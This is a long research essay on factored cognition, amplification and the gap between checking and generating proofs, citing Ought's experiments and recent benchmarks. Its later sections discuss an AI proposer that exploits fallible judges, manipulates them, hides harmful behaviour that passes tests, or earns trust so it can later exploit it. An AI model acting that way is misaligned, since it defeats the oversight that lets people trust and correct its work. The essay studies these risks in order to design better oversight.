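Ought's other experiments in 2018 were closer to HCH. In an app called Mosaic, a participant saw one question and could answer it or send subquestions to others. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations took part in each of seven one-hour sessions. They mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds per question or subquestion.

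The groups solved only a few of the questions. One person needs 5–10 minutes to answer such a question, but Ought estimated that a group splitting it up needs at least one to two hours, about 12 times as long. If that estimate refers to elapsed time, the total working time is even longer, because several people were working at once.

Ought called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" on this evidence, and was confident that the participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time. It thought the experiments probably hadn't reached the difficult part of the problem. The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so Ought preferred to limit how much they could read and write instead, for instance to 400 characters. To save time, it planned to let some participants see everything and directly answer the subquestions that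 seemed least informative. These "oracles" differ from Harth's decomposition oracle, which names the questions to ask rather than answering them.

### From finding answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought stopped splitting up the search for answers and began splitting up the evaluation of answers. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Dividing any interesting task took an extremely large tree of work. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, decomposition doesn't need to reproduce their ability. With the last reason, Ought backs away from the claim that the tree can find everything itself.

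In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was honestly describing a music review. The experts had read the review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. She could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge decided between them in the same way. The experts couldn't misquote the review.

Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, without producing a decision. Ought's remedy was to have the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest, much as in debate.

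Ought had also hoped that participants would learn good strategies for choosing questions by playing repeatedly. They found some useful tactics, but many applied only to music reviews or the rules of the game. Ought concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the strategies, and that a background in probability and logic helped. So even for evaluation, working out how to split the task seemed to need the kind of long, undivided effort that the scheme was meant to replace.

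### Companies as evidence

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people should have expected poor results. He argues that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows that humans split problems badly.

A commenter replied that companies accomplish things no individual could, often by dividing the work. Wentworth answered that 100 people have 100 times as many hours, and that one of them could always do the whole task alone. The question for factored cognition is how well the group does when nobody does a large part of the task. He accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show, but he worries that a project like making AI safe may contain at least one subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial.

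Wei Dai objected that a company's employees have different interests, while copies in an HCH tree would share theirs. Economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend heavily on such conflicts of interest, and HCH would also have unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks much of the difficulty is finding out which contributions were useful, which is hard even when everyone is honest. Another participant gave the example of his housemates during the pandemic, who trusted each other to report risky activities truthfully but still spent hours a week negotiating rules until they put a price on each unit of risk.

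Wentworth also described how a tree of well-meaning workers could go wrong. One worker ignores her question and sends back an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the argument is persuasive, each level passes it on whether or not it is correct. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top may be the ones that spread best. Lean would prevent this from introducing an error into a formal proof, but it couldn't prevent a persuasive but useless lemma from taking up everyone's time.

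Companies are only rough evidence about HCH. Employees have conflicting interests, which make it harder to work together, but they also remember earlier work and know what the project is for, which makes it easier. HCH should do better than companies if most of their trouble comes from conflict, and worse if it comes from explaining things to each other, since HCH's workers have less shared background. The relay player's ten-page document fits the second explanation.

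### Whether anyone tested the prediction

Harth's prediction has held, but nobody seems to have run the experiment that would test it. None of Ought's published experiments asked people who didn't know a subject to solve a hard textbook exercise by splitting it into a tree of subproblems. Ought's later posts are about forecasting and then about Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises papers.

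The theorem provers described earlier use fairly short calls to a model to solve problems much harder than most textbook exercises, but they don't test the prediction either, because the model already knows the material. A fair test would also need to compare the tree with the same people working alone for hours or days. Otherwise, the tree could fail just because the exercise was too hard for them.

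### When somebody supplies the split

Ought (2020) came closer to isolating the value of a good split, though its task was judging claims. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with quotations, either directly (depth 1) or through subclaims that each had their own quotations (depth 2). A second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

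The results cover 49 arguments at each depth and 2,722 judgements. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the system accepted.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Ought chose the cut-offs behind these figures after seeing the data, and called the method brittle. With other reasonable cut-offs, precision at depth 2 fell to 60% and accuracy to 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the difference between depths 1 and 2 may be due to chance. Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard to accept a true claim, just as a proof sketch with many lemmas often fails because one lemma does.

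Many mistakes came from missing evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that the activists were older, but no short quotation showed it. Proofs leave less room for this kind of ambiguity, though an unstated assumption in a step can mislead a reader in a similar way.

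Results are much better when somebody has written down an exact way to split the problem. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's 2018 experiments used five such tasks. Besides the shuffling task, their system followed chains of variable assignments, found shortest paths in a graph, found which connected part of a graph contained a given point, and summed a function over all strings matching a pattern. In the last task, a star in a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* stands for either 0 or 1. A hand-written program split that pattern into 00\*1\*\* and 01\*1\*\*, and the model only had to answer the two smaller questions and learn from their sum.

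The model learned all five tasks without being given correct answers to the full questions, and it learned at most somewhat more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. The experiment tested whether training remains stable when a model learns from its own earlier answers, but it did not test the ability to find decompositions.

Ought reached a similar result with a prototype that records the steps a person takes to answer a question and reuses them. A programmer used it to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. The prototype could then evaluate every other expression without further help. Two examples were enough because the programmer already had a complete algorithm.

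A more recent example is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), in which Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle takes about a million moves, and each call chose one, given the current arrangement, the previous move and a rule. The rule was to move the smallest disk to the next peg on every other turn and, on the turns in between, to make the only legal move that left that disk in place. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes.

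If each call is right 99.8% of the time, a run without voting contains about 2,000 mistakes. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of choosing a wrong move to about (0.002/0.998)³, or eight in a billion, even when all the wrong answers agree, so the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that small, unreliable workers can carry out a very long plan. But the prompt already contained the rule that solves the puzzle. Voting also works only when the right answer is the most common one, so it can't supply a lemma that no worker has thought of.

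### When the model has to find the split

Ought made an early attempt to have models choose subquestions. It trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on examples of people splitting up estimation problems. For example, one can estimate how many cells are in a frog by dividing the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. On new problems, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. A second system split up questions such as "Which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded most recently?", looked up the parts on Google, and answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

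*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, with and without examples of how to split the problems correctly. The model first decides whether a problem is simple enough to solve directly. If it isn't, the model writes subproblems, new calls solve them or split them again, and another call merges the results. A subproblem can refer to another subproblem's answer, but a call that splits a subproblem is never given the larger problem that the subproblem came from.

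One task was to take the letter at a given position, such as the second, from every word in a list and join the letters. When the prompt contained examples of splitting this task, recursive splitting began to beat the best undivided method at a list length somewhere between 20 and 50 words. When the examples came only from other tasks, it overtook a different undivided method between 10 and 20 words. On a second task, replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, the crossover came between five and seven words. Splitting didn't help on shorter lists. In both comparisons, the undivided method got several attempts, to keep the computing roughly equal.

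The model had less to find than this suggests. Even the general prompt described two strategies, one of which was to cut the data into equal parts and repeat the same instruction on each. One of its examples used this strategy to find the longest word in a list. Picking letters from a list of words can be split in the same way, so the model mainly had to recognise that the strategy applied.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also work out when splitting can pay. Ignoring the chance that a later call repairs an earlier mistake, the whole procedure succeeds with probability

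P(good split) × P(good merge) × P(every subproblem solved).

If splitting and merging each succeed 95% of the time and each of four subproblems is solved 97% of the time, multiplying these probabilities gives about 80%, so splitting is worthwhile only if the model solves the original problem directly less than 80% of the time. Since no probability is above 1, splitting is worthwhile only if the splitting and merging steps together are more reliable than solving the problem directly.

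A long list easily meets this condition, because anyone can cut it in half. Harth's eigenvalue exercise barely meets it, if at all, because finding the split is most of the work. Dividing the work should therefore help mainly with problems whose parts are long or laborious, and less with problems whose parts are hard to identify.

Experiments on unsolved problems are a better test, because nobody can put the right way to split the problem in the prompt. In Epoch's test on integer sequences, the option to delegate made no difference, but this result is hard to interpret because each agent could work on a conjecture for a long time by itself. Nobody has published a version of this experiment that strictly limits how much each call may read and do.

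## Whether language models check proofs better than they find them

Ought moved from finding answers to judging them partly because judging is often easier. Lean makes formal proofs easier to check than to find, but mathematicians mostly write in ordinary prose, which a person or a trained model has to check. Trained models often accept flawed proofs and reject correct ones.

### How to measure the gap

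The obvious test is to have one model write some proofs and judge others, and to score both tasks using experts' grades. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing at random would give the right verdict on about half of all proofs and would almost never produce a correct proof.

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, avoided this problem by measuring both writing and judging on one scale, the quality of answers. They compared the average quality of a model's answers with the quality of the answer that a discriminator, a model trained to predict flaws, rated best out of many. The difference measures how much judgement adds. They also tried choosing the answer whose written critique was least severe. On simple tasks such as addition and alphabetising, this worked better than using the discriminator, though a person had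 checked that the critiques were valid.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's answers improve when it keeps only those it scores highly. On grade-school word problems, one scoring method gave a relative gap of 7.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters, −6.1% for a related model with 14 billion and 4.6% for one with 72 billion. A negative gap means that the answers the model scored highly were worse than its average ones. These models are old, but the results show that a model doesn't automatically judge answers better than it generates them.

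A checker's measured accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and flawed proofs in the test. If 90% are flawed, a checker that rejects everything is 90% accurate. On one unbalanced test, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that a small classifier and a simple rule of thumb both outperformed many language models. Researchers therefore usually report separate rates for correct and flawed proofs.

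### Eleven models as provers and judges

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on both writing and checking proofs. The models wrote proofs for 245 university problems, 45 of them at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, and judged 888 model-written proofs that experts had already graded.

To put the two roles on one scale, let p be the share of a model's proofs that are correct, t the chance that it accepts a correct proof, and f the chance that it accepts a flawed one. If it discards every proof it rejects, the share of correct proofs among the rest is

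pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The last column of the table applies this formula to Kong and colleagues' figures for five of the models.

| Model | Exam problems proved | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct after filtering (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 48.9% | 78.9% | 26.7% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 78.1% | 29.4% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 51% |
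| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.2% | 95.2% | 61.3% | 3% |

By this estimate, judgement helps every model, but it most helps models that already write good proofs. This assumes that models judge their own proofs as well as they judge others'. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that a model had trouble judging consistently. A trained checker, rather than experts, graded the proofs in the first column.

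Models sometimes reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues also required the model's explanation to match the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's success rate on flawed proofs fell from 73% to 55%.

On 31 exam problems that appeared in both tests, models that wrote better proofs were better at rejecting flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting correct ones. GPT-5.5 often rejected proofs for leaving out steps that mathematicians conventionally omit. It also missed kinds of error that it seldom made itself. Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, occurred in only 2% of its own failed proofs but in 22% of the flawed proofs it accepted.

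### Agreement with experts

Models are somewhat better at checking proofs of Olympiad problems. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three sets of expert-graded proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were much less consistent when they judged the same proof again. Some accepted a flawed proof by repeating its bad reasoning, and others filled in a missing step without counting the gap as a flaw.

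For proofs in graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 to 0.64 between a model and individual experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87% of their grades for the quality of a solution, while a model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67%. On one part of a problem, which depended on earlier parts, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the model 33% of the time.

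Some of the strongest models' apparent errors in checking proofs are mistakes by the experts who marked the proofs. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2025), Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 Olympiad proofs that experts had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. They concluded that nine contained critical errors the experts had missed, nine had minor errors, and GPT-5 had no good reason to reject the other two. For a much smaller model, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense.

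### Training a checker

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write proofs and to find flaws in them. Checkers tend to report flaws that aren't there, so the developers added a second check of the reported flaws. They also rewarded the prover for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As the proofs became harder to judge, the developers labeled them using many more rounds of automatic checking and trained the checker on those labels. According to Huang and colleagues, the system runs 64 separate checks on each candidate proof, so a single Olympiad problem can take thousands of calls.

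Kong and colleagues started with a model that caught 52% of flawed proofs in a test set of 94. They trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs, rewarding it for giving the right reasons, and it then caught 77%. When a proof had to pass eight separate checks, it caught 85% and still accepted 79% of correct proofs. GPT-5.5 caught 80% on the same test but accepted only 63% of correct proofs.

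Eight checks would have helped much more if their errors had been independent. A flawed proof with a 23% chance of passing each check would then pass all eight about once in 128,000 tries. In the test, 15% of flawed proofs passed all eight. The checks were eight runs of the same model, and a model that misses a flaw once will often miss it again.

### When nearly every candidate is wrong

When a weak prover makes many attempts, a learned checker's ordinary errors are as harmful as loopholes in an exact checker. Suppose one candidate proof in a million is correct, and the checker accepts every correct proof and one in a thousand wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, it would accept one correct proof and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 0.1% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

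If the prover were better and one candidate in ten were right, 99% of the proofs the same checker accepted would be right. If only one candidate in a million were right, the checker would need a false-acceptance rate of about one in a million for half the proofs it accepted to be right. None of the learned checkers described here has a rate close to that. Even if one candidate in a hundred were right, only about 5% of the proofs that passed Kong and colleagues' eight checks would be correct.

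*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that accepted proofs are somewhat more likely to be correct when all the judges must agree, but that a majority vote accepts more of the correct proofs.

A judge's errors do less damage when answers vary gradually in quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Choosing the highest-scored of 4,096 candidates gave half the improvement that a perfect judge would have given. But the simulated errors were random. If training rewards a prover for whatever the judge accepts, the prover may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites evidence that true quality can then rise before falling.

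### Leike and Wentworth

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of his main reasons for optimism. If this is true, people can have AI systems do research and focus on judging the results. He cited proof search and similar formal problems, as well as peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12, yet committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

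That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees could also agree and both be wrong.

John Wentworth replied with *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that people's intuition that checking is easier comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, but no method can tell for every program whether it stops.

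Commenters objected that the author of a program can include a proof that it stops, and that a checker can send back anything too hard to follow. This is a good answer for mathematics, where a proof is supposed to supply its own evidence. Wentworth's deeper concern was an author who is trying to fool the checker. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. A commenter replied that nobody could write a paper without errors either, and that confirming a flaw is usually easy once somebody points it out. (Obfuscated arguments are the exception, because nobody can locate the flaw.)

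In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth gave a more everyday example. He thinks most things in his house are worse than they should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. He expects the same problem whenever people delegate work, and thinks it would recur at every level of HCH. A commenter pointed out that a proof is probably much easier to check than an air conditioner.

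Leike and Wentworth disagree less about proofs than about research on AI safety. In a discussion of *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth agreed that evaluation is much easier in mathematics, which he attributed to its robust definitions. Leike conceded that people probably couldn't avoid accepting some bad safety proposals. He thought missing good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, since more computing can produce more proposals.

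For formal proofs, the evidence clearly favours Leike. For proofs in prose, it favours him when the prover is already good, since using GPT-5.5's judgement would raise the share of correct proofs from about 49% to 74%. But by his own standard, the learned checkers fail when the prover is weak, which is when checking is most needed. Good proofs are then rare, and the checkers accept far too many bad ones. The tests may also understate Wentworth's concern, since nobody had trained the provers to fool these judges.

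### Whether splitting a proof helps the checker

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their method has a model read the whole proof, then examine each half closely, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any check finds an error. On 1,000 expert-graded Olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of the flawed ones with a single reading and 82% with this method. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

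Some of the gain came from checking more than once, since repeated checks of the whole proof also caught more errors. But dividing the proof worked better with the same amount of compute. Going straight to small pieces worked well on some sets of proofs and less well on others. The test doesn't fully reproduce the conditions of factored cognition, because it asked the model to concentrate on one part of a proof without limiting what the model could read.

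In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough division. Their system rewrites an answer as a series of small steps, each with a stated justification, and judges the steps in separate calls. On 100 science questions, each attempted three times, 56% of the model's first answers were correct. Of the answers whose every step passed, 88% were correct, but the system accepted an answer in only 35% of attempts.

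Taking eight answers and keeping only those with strong agreement did about as well for the same amount of output. It was right 83% of the time at the same coverage, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate run with a weaker setup, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the system failed to rewrite the answer as valid steps. So dividing an argument for checking can be difficult. Gupta and colleagues didn't test a judge that reads the whole argument at once. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee sound steps. An outside model examined all 105 accepted arguments and rejected 25 that had reached the right answer.

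Checking individual steps too strictly can also make a model less accurate. Naik and colleagues found that a strict step-by-step prompt led models to reject many correct proofs. The prompt reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27%, perhaps because the model missed how a later part of the proof resolved an apparent problem.

Other flaws don't appear in any single step. Someone might claim to prove that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n, but cover only even n. Every line could be correct, so a worker who saw only one line would have no reason to object. To notice the missing case, someone has to compare the argument with the statement it is supposed to prove.

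## Schemes with an undivided proposer and a divided evaluator

The argument against amplification assumes that the workers who check a proof must also find it. A training method can instead let one model search for the proof in any way and use a tree of limited workers only to judge the result.

### Training on verdicts

For Harth's eigenvalue exercise, a round of training might go like this:

1. The model reads the exercise and writes several attempted proofs. Nobody asks it to split the work. It may begin with "T has a real eigenvalue" simply because that line seems likely after everything it has read.
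2. A worker at the top of the tree receives one attempt, breaks it into claims and sends each claim to a copy with the definitions it needs. One copy expands a bracket, and another looks up the theorem about spaces of odd dimension.
3. The top worker combines the replies, checks that the claims together prove what the exercise asks, and scores the attempt.
4. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
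5. In the next round the workers can consult the improved model, which may let them judge harder proofs.

No worker has to think of using an eigenvalue. In distillation by imitation, however, the tree writes the answer and the model learns to reproduce it without the tree. If no worker thinks of using an eigenvalue, the model has no proof to copy.

But imitation has a safety advantage. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that iterated amplification should keep the stronger system trustworthy because all of its abilities come from human supervision. A model trained on verdicts produces ideas that don't come from its supervisors, who only choose among them.

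Yudkowsky considered exact imitation the most interesting part of Christiano's approach. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he argues that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, which isn't true of a system trained to maximise that person's approval. But he thought exact copying was harder than outperforming the original. For example, he thought a program that imitates a particular Go master well enough to fool a scholar would be harder to build than one that beats the master. Christiano replied that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and that his approach didn't rely on it.

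### Creative leaps as a search

Christiano accepted that people sometimes solve problems by a stroke of insight. He suggested that amplification could simulate this with a brute-force search. Workers would generate many proposals of the kind a person might make and test each one, without anyone needing to explain where the good proposal came from.

A commenter pointed out that the workers would need a way to avoid all testing the same proposals. Christiano answered that they could pick at random. This adds little work when the proposals are equally likely to be right. If one of N proposals is right, N random picks will include it about 63% of the time, and 3N picks about 95%.

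Christiano was more concerned that such a powerful search might find a proposal that attacks the evaluation process, such as a wrong but very persuasive argument. The main question would then be whether the workers can judge proposals securely. He noted that they can put far more work into judging than went into the search, and he thought the most interesting question was whether people could split the judging among workers who each see very little.

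The commenter also thought that brute force gave up a safety advantage, since a more selective search could avoid dangerous proposals from the start. Christiano agreed that his suggestion only turned the problem of finding a good solution into the problem of securely recognising one.

### Whether the gap is superficial

Christiano made a stronger claim in 2016. He acknowledged that judging experts' arguments might look easier than solving problems from scratch, but thought the gap was "probably only superficial", because a group that can evaluate arguments can create them much more easily.

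Whether this is right depends on what the group can evaluate. In the earlier example of a proof that needs three unlikely ideas, workers needed about a million attempts if they could judge only complete proofs, but about 300 if they could confirm each idea separately. If each attempt takes eight hours of work to write and judge, a million attempts take eight million hours, or 4,000 years of full-time work for one person. The gap is very large even though the group can evaluate finished proofs well.

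To manage with only 300 attempts, the group must be able to tell whether an unfinished proof is on the right track, meaning that some way of completing it exists. The symbol-by-symbol method for Gödel's problem showed that, in general, this can be as hard to determine as whether the theorem has a proof at all.

Christiano's claim holds for an evaluator that can judge promise as well as correctness. A chess master has something like this ability, but checking the steps of a finished proof neither requires nor provides it.

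### A tree that nobody runs

Christiano's answer to figures like eight million hours was that the amplified process is hypothetical and only the distilled model has to be fast. In his 2016 illustration, the model answers in one second and the amplified version may take a day, which allows up to 86,400 calls to the model. Training then teaches the model to give the day-long answer in a second. After ten rounds, the model stands in for a tree of more than 10^49 calls, but nobody has spent more than a day on any one training question. He expected progress to depend mainly on how quickly the model can learn new things, not on how efficiently the tree is organised.

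This only works if the model has a shortcut to learn. Suppose exactly one of about a trillion (2^40) ideas solves a problem. A worker could ask one copy whether the first half of the list contains the right idea and another copy about the second half, and the copies could keep halving their lists in the same way until each has a single idea to test. To distil this, one would train the model on pairs of ideas, then on groups of four, and so on for 40 rounds.

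By round 20, each group contains about a million ideas, and only one group in a million contains the right idea. A model that always outputs "no" is accurate 99.9999% of the time, and random training examples will almost never include the group with the right idea. Unless some pattern distinguishes that group, the model learns to always output "no", and the error carries into the later rounds.

This helps explain why Harth rules out brute force for HCH, even as a way of finding good decompositions. Christiano's reply on efficiency therefore doesn't support his suggestion about creative leaps when the search is large and has no pattern, but it does help when the search has regularities that a model can learn, as in chess.

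### When every attempt fails

Training on verdicts doesn't ask the model to summarise a search, but it does need a success to reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain the problem for a common method in which the model makes a group of attempts at each question. An attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its influence on the model is

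(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it scores about +2.65 and each failure scores about −0.38, so the model shifts towards the successful approach. If all eight fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model's chance of success on a question is one in a thousand per attempt, less than 1% of groups of eight will contain a success. If the chance is one in a billion, about one group in 125 million will.

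Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Ordinary reward training lowered the share of problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. A different procedure raised it by 9.8 points over the original models. In each round, the researchers identified problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reward training.

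The teacher in effect acted as an oracle during training, since it supplied ideas that the model couldn't reach by itself. That is useful when a better teacher exists, but there may not be one for an unsolved problem.

The alternative is to make the model explore more. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), which studies training on rewards that a program can verify, explains that most new strategies fail, so a model that tries many of them gets worse for a while. In one experiment, adding a novelty bonus to the reward damaged abilities the model already had. The paper proposes having one copy of the model explore and a separate copy optimise.

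A strong proposer needs less help of this kind. GPT-6 Astra solved some open Erdős problems in most of its attempts, so training on those problems would have had many successes to reward. Training on the 56 problems where all 172 attempts failed would have had no successes to reward.

### Proposals that exploit the evaluator

Training the prover on the tree's verdicts rewards any attempt the tree accepts. When the prover is weak, most of the attempts a fallible checker accepts can be wrong. Training doesn't fix this if it makes all accepted attempts more common by the same factor. If the tree accepts ten wrong proofs for every correct one at the start, it will still do so at the end, when nearly every attempt passes.

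Yudkowsky expected a capable proposer to exploit its judges deliberately. He imagined training something very intelligent to win high approval ratings from people of below-average intelligence who each live for one day. He thought it would manipulate them by default. Christiano agreed that a group of trustworthy workers can carry out a search that nobody should trust, and said that amplification works only if it improves the system without running such a search.

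Yudkowsky also described a subtler problem. Testing that something has a property X is often easy, but people want something designed for X and nothing else. His example is a program that solves the Rubik's Cube and secretly uses the computer's memory to transmit radio signals. Running the program on scrambled cubes would confirm that it solves them without revealing the transmissions.

A formal proof is much less exposed to this than a program, because whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on the prover's motives. Research advice is more exposed. *Unexploitable search*, by researchers working with the UK AI Security Institute, considers a model that recommends sound experiments but systematically fails to mention what the people it advises have overlooked. Many answers would earn about the same reward, so the model can choose the ones that serve a hidden goal.

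The researchers propose a game between two models that would force the proposer to vary its answers. They assume that every harmful answer has a harmless neighbour with nearly the same score. Even with this assumption, ideal play guarantees only that at least half of the answers are harmless. One commenter saw no way to raise that share from half to nearly all.

Another safeguard is to train an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge either questioned one model or heard two models argue for different answers. When the single model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges who questioned it were less accurate than those who heard a debate. In versions where a person played the single model's role, many of the judges' mistakes happened because that person had obscured the relevant evidence. A tree that judges one proposer's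 work without an opponent is in the same weaker position as the judges who questioned a single model.

Splitting the judgement may also make manipulation harder to notice. In the deception experiment from the first section, the evaluators lost sight of their purpose when they divided the task. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, preserving that purpose is still an open problem.

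### What the evaluator has to know

A reader can check Poincaré's claim about non-Euclidean geometry without knowing why it occurred to him. So an evaluator checking a finished proof needs to understand the steps but not the proposer's reasons for trying them. Those reasons matter when the proposer offers a judgement without a proof, for example that a conjecture is probably true or that a plan is safe.

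Christiano thought that people could sometimes trust such a judgement because it works. If a system that reasons like Ramanujan makes many conjectures, and all the ones mathematicians can check turn out to be true, that is evidence for the others. A worker can investigate the system's record as an ordinary subquestion. But the record would look the same if the system told the truth only to earn trust that it planned to exploit later. To tell the difference, the workers would have to understand what was happening inside the system.

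The earlier objection about how much work it takes to study a Ramanujan-like system applies here. Wei Dai raised it in the discussion of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* and thought the work might grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the computation. Even if understanding a computation of n steps took only n² steps, the evaluator for a prover that ran for a trillion steps would have to run for 10^24 steps.

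He also suspected that an overseer who understood everything about the model it was training would in effect be programming it by hand, one small adjustment at a time. He doubted this could compete with ordinary machine learning, where nobody has to understand the result.

Christiano hoped to make the task easier by giving the overseer access to the proposer's internal workings, an idea he called informed oversight. He also argued that the overseer would be stronger than the proposer, because it could call the latest model many times while judging a weaker one. If a proposal contained a hidden search for ways to cause harm, he argued, the overseer would only have to repeat the kinds of search the proposal itself performs, which should be easier than finding the proposal. Christiano called informed oversight a hard problem but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. His argument doesn't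 settle Wei Dai's question, because working out what an unfamiliar network is searching for is harder than repeating a search.

A recent theorem concerns knowledge of the solution itself. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked whether a prover can convince a verifier that a solution exists without revealing it, when checking a solution depends on a black box such as human judgement. Their example is a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns, where a solution is the label of an all-zero row.

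With m = 20, the table has about a million rows. Someone who knows the right row can confirm it with 20 look-ups, but someone who doesn't may need about two million to find it, even if she abandons each row at the first 1. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no protocol can reliably convince a verifier that such a row exists while preventing her from recovering one. She has to look up the entries herself to avoid being fooled, and those look-ups lead her to the right row. The result extends to debate, but it doesn't apply if the black box digitally signs each answer.

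In this example the evaluator ends up knowing the solution but learns nothing about how the prover found it. This is harmless for a proof, but it is why the theorem gives no assurance about the proposer's motives.

### Who finds and who checks

The schemes differ in how they divide the work:

| Scheme | Who finds the solution | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification with imitation | The tree of workers | The same tree |
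| Amplification with rewards | An undivided model | The tree of workers |
| Debate | One debater, who also splits the argument | An opponent looks for a flaw, and a judge decides one small claim |
| Training on checkable rewards | An undivided model | A program, such as Lean |

Premise 3, that the limited workers must find solutions as well as check them, holds only for the first row. In the other three rows, the workers can judge a proof they could not have found.

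Debate requires the least from the judge, who rules only on the disputed claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol in which the first debater wins if the opponent disputes nothing, so the opponent has to know what to dispute.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) calculate an opponent's chance of catching a false claim when he doesn't know where the flaw is. In their example, Alice supports a claim by saying that two-thirds of 99 research papers agree with it. If most of the papers don't, then at least a quarter of those she counts as agreeing do not. Bob can pick one of the papers she counts at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. With three levels of splitting like this, his chance is at least 1 in 64, although the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom.

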